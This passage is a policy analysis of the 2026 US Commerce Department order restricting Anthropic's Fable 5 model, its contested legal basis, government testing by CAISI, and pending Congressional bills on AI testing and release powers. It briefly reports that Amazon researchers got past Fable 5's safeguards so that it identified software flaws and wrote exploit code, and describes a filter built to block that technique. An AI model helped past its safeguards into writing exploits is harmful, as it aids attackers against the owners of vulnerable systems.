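The Brennan Center reports that allies of the administration deny the dispute affected how the government treated Anthropic's models. Some evidence supports them. The order against Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department, which lifted it in less than three weeks, and in the same month the White House also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a binding order, and Transformer's account of why Burns lost the job suggests hostility towards Anthropic. The order may have been binding because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't. The evidence doesn't settle the question, and that uncertainty is a good reason not to let the same department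 buy AI, fight its makers in court and judge their models.

### What the Fable 5 restriction rested on

The government took its strongest known action against a frontier model in a letter that Lutnick signed on June 12, not through any testing scheme.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for particular exports. It has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a law that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence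 when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The restriction went much further than that regulation suggests. It covered people from every foreign country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

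It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the model's weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power yet.

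The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. This does transfer some of the model's ability abroad. The Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the US exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the Commerce Department lifted the restriction a week later, so a court may never rule on the issue.

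The factual basis for the restriction is also uncertain. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers whose report prompted it had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

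Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and said the law didn't require them to.

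Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the tests had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CAISI's findings would help show which account is right, but the centre had just stopped publishing.

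Anthropic later found in its own tests that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same flaws. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep those flaws from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because a way around the safeguards might also have worked for more dangerous requests.

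Commerce eased the restriction in stages. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners, reportedly around 100 organisations, use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the ban on Fable 5, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That wording is too vague for another developer to know what it would have to do.

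Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interfered with harmless coding work more often. SecurityBrief reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new protections. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers called the new ones "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this account. The public therefore learned of the favourable government test from Anthropic, whose protections were being tested.

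### After a bad result

A bad result in the US classified process has no binding consequences. If the NSA decides on day 29 that a model can break into power companies, the developer can still release it to trusted partners on day 31. The Brennan Center notes that the order doesn't settle what happens if the testers run out of time or disagree with the developer about how to fix a problem.

But a sensible developer would treat the result as more than advice. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This threat may well work, but developers can't know which findings would lead to a letter or how to appeal against one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a process set out in law, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts.

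In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the company, and it can make the company's promises binding. A company that ignores such a request faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses access, which would be €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These powers would be least effective against an open-weight model, because a recall wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

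UK AISI can't give orders, but it can pass its findings to people who can act on them. Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their systems, and that AISI's findings feed into regulation. Transformer also reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several flaws that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, or the developers may not have been free to mention its work.

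A developer has the widest choice of responses to a bad result from its own tests. It can retrain the model, add a filter, limit who gets access or cancel the release, and it can do any of these the same day. In most cases, nobody outside the company can overrule its choice.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would change who can test or stop a model, but as of early December 2026 none seems to have become law. Some would give CAISI a firmer legal position, and others would require outside testing.

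| Bill | Main effect on testing | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI in law | House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Moves CAISI out of NIST and has it license private auditors | Discussion draft, summer 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires independent audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
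| House "kill switch" bill | Lets the government shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Requires government testing before release | In a Senate committee since September 29, 2025 |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's Senate bill | Text not public | Still in drafting on September 10, 2026 |

The AI Security and Innovation Act had got furthest by the summer. The committee's vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would guarantee the centre's right to publish, which CAISI lost in June.

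The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets. Moving the centre to the Pentagon would give it access to similar expertise but would worsen the conflict of interest over Anthropic.

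The Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would establish CAISI in the Commerce Department, with a director appointed by the secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found this override too broad, so the sponsors began proposing parts of the draft separately.

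*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a bill for audits and transparency reports. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors are still independent of the developers. This is a rare attempt to provide oversight of the testers themselves. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation.

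The "kill switch" bill is more about power over releases than testing. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a law could at least replace a doubtful reading of export rules with a power that Congress had debated.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the toughest of these on testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department programme before release. The rule would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and carry fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

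Unlike the NSA's threshold, that number is public, so a developer can work out in advance whether the rule applies. But it measures the size of the training run, so the programme would miss a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking. The minimum fine is also low. A company that expected to earn $1 billion by releasing a model a month early might pay only $30 million, so the government would need to set the fine well above the minimum to deter it.

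Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft, which the public hadn't seen. According to IAPP, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements at the time, so industry resistance may not be the main obstacle.

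Interest in AI safety is growing in Congress. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety group on November 19. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
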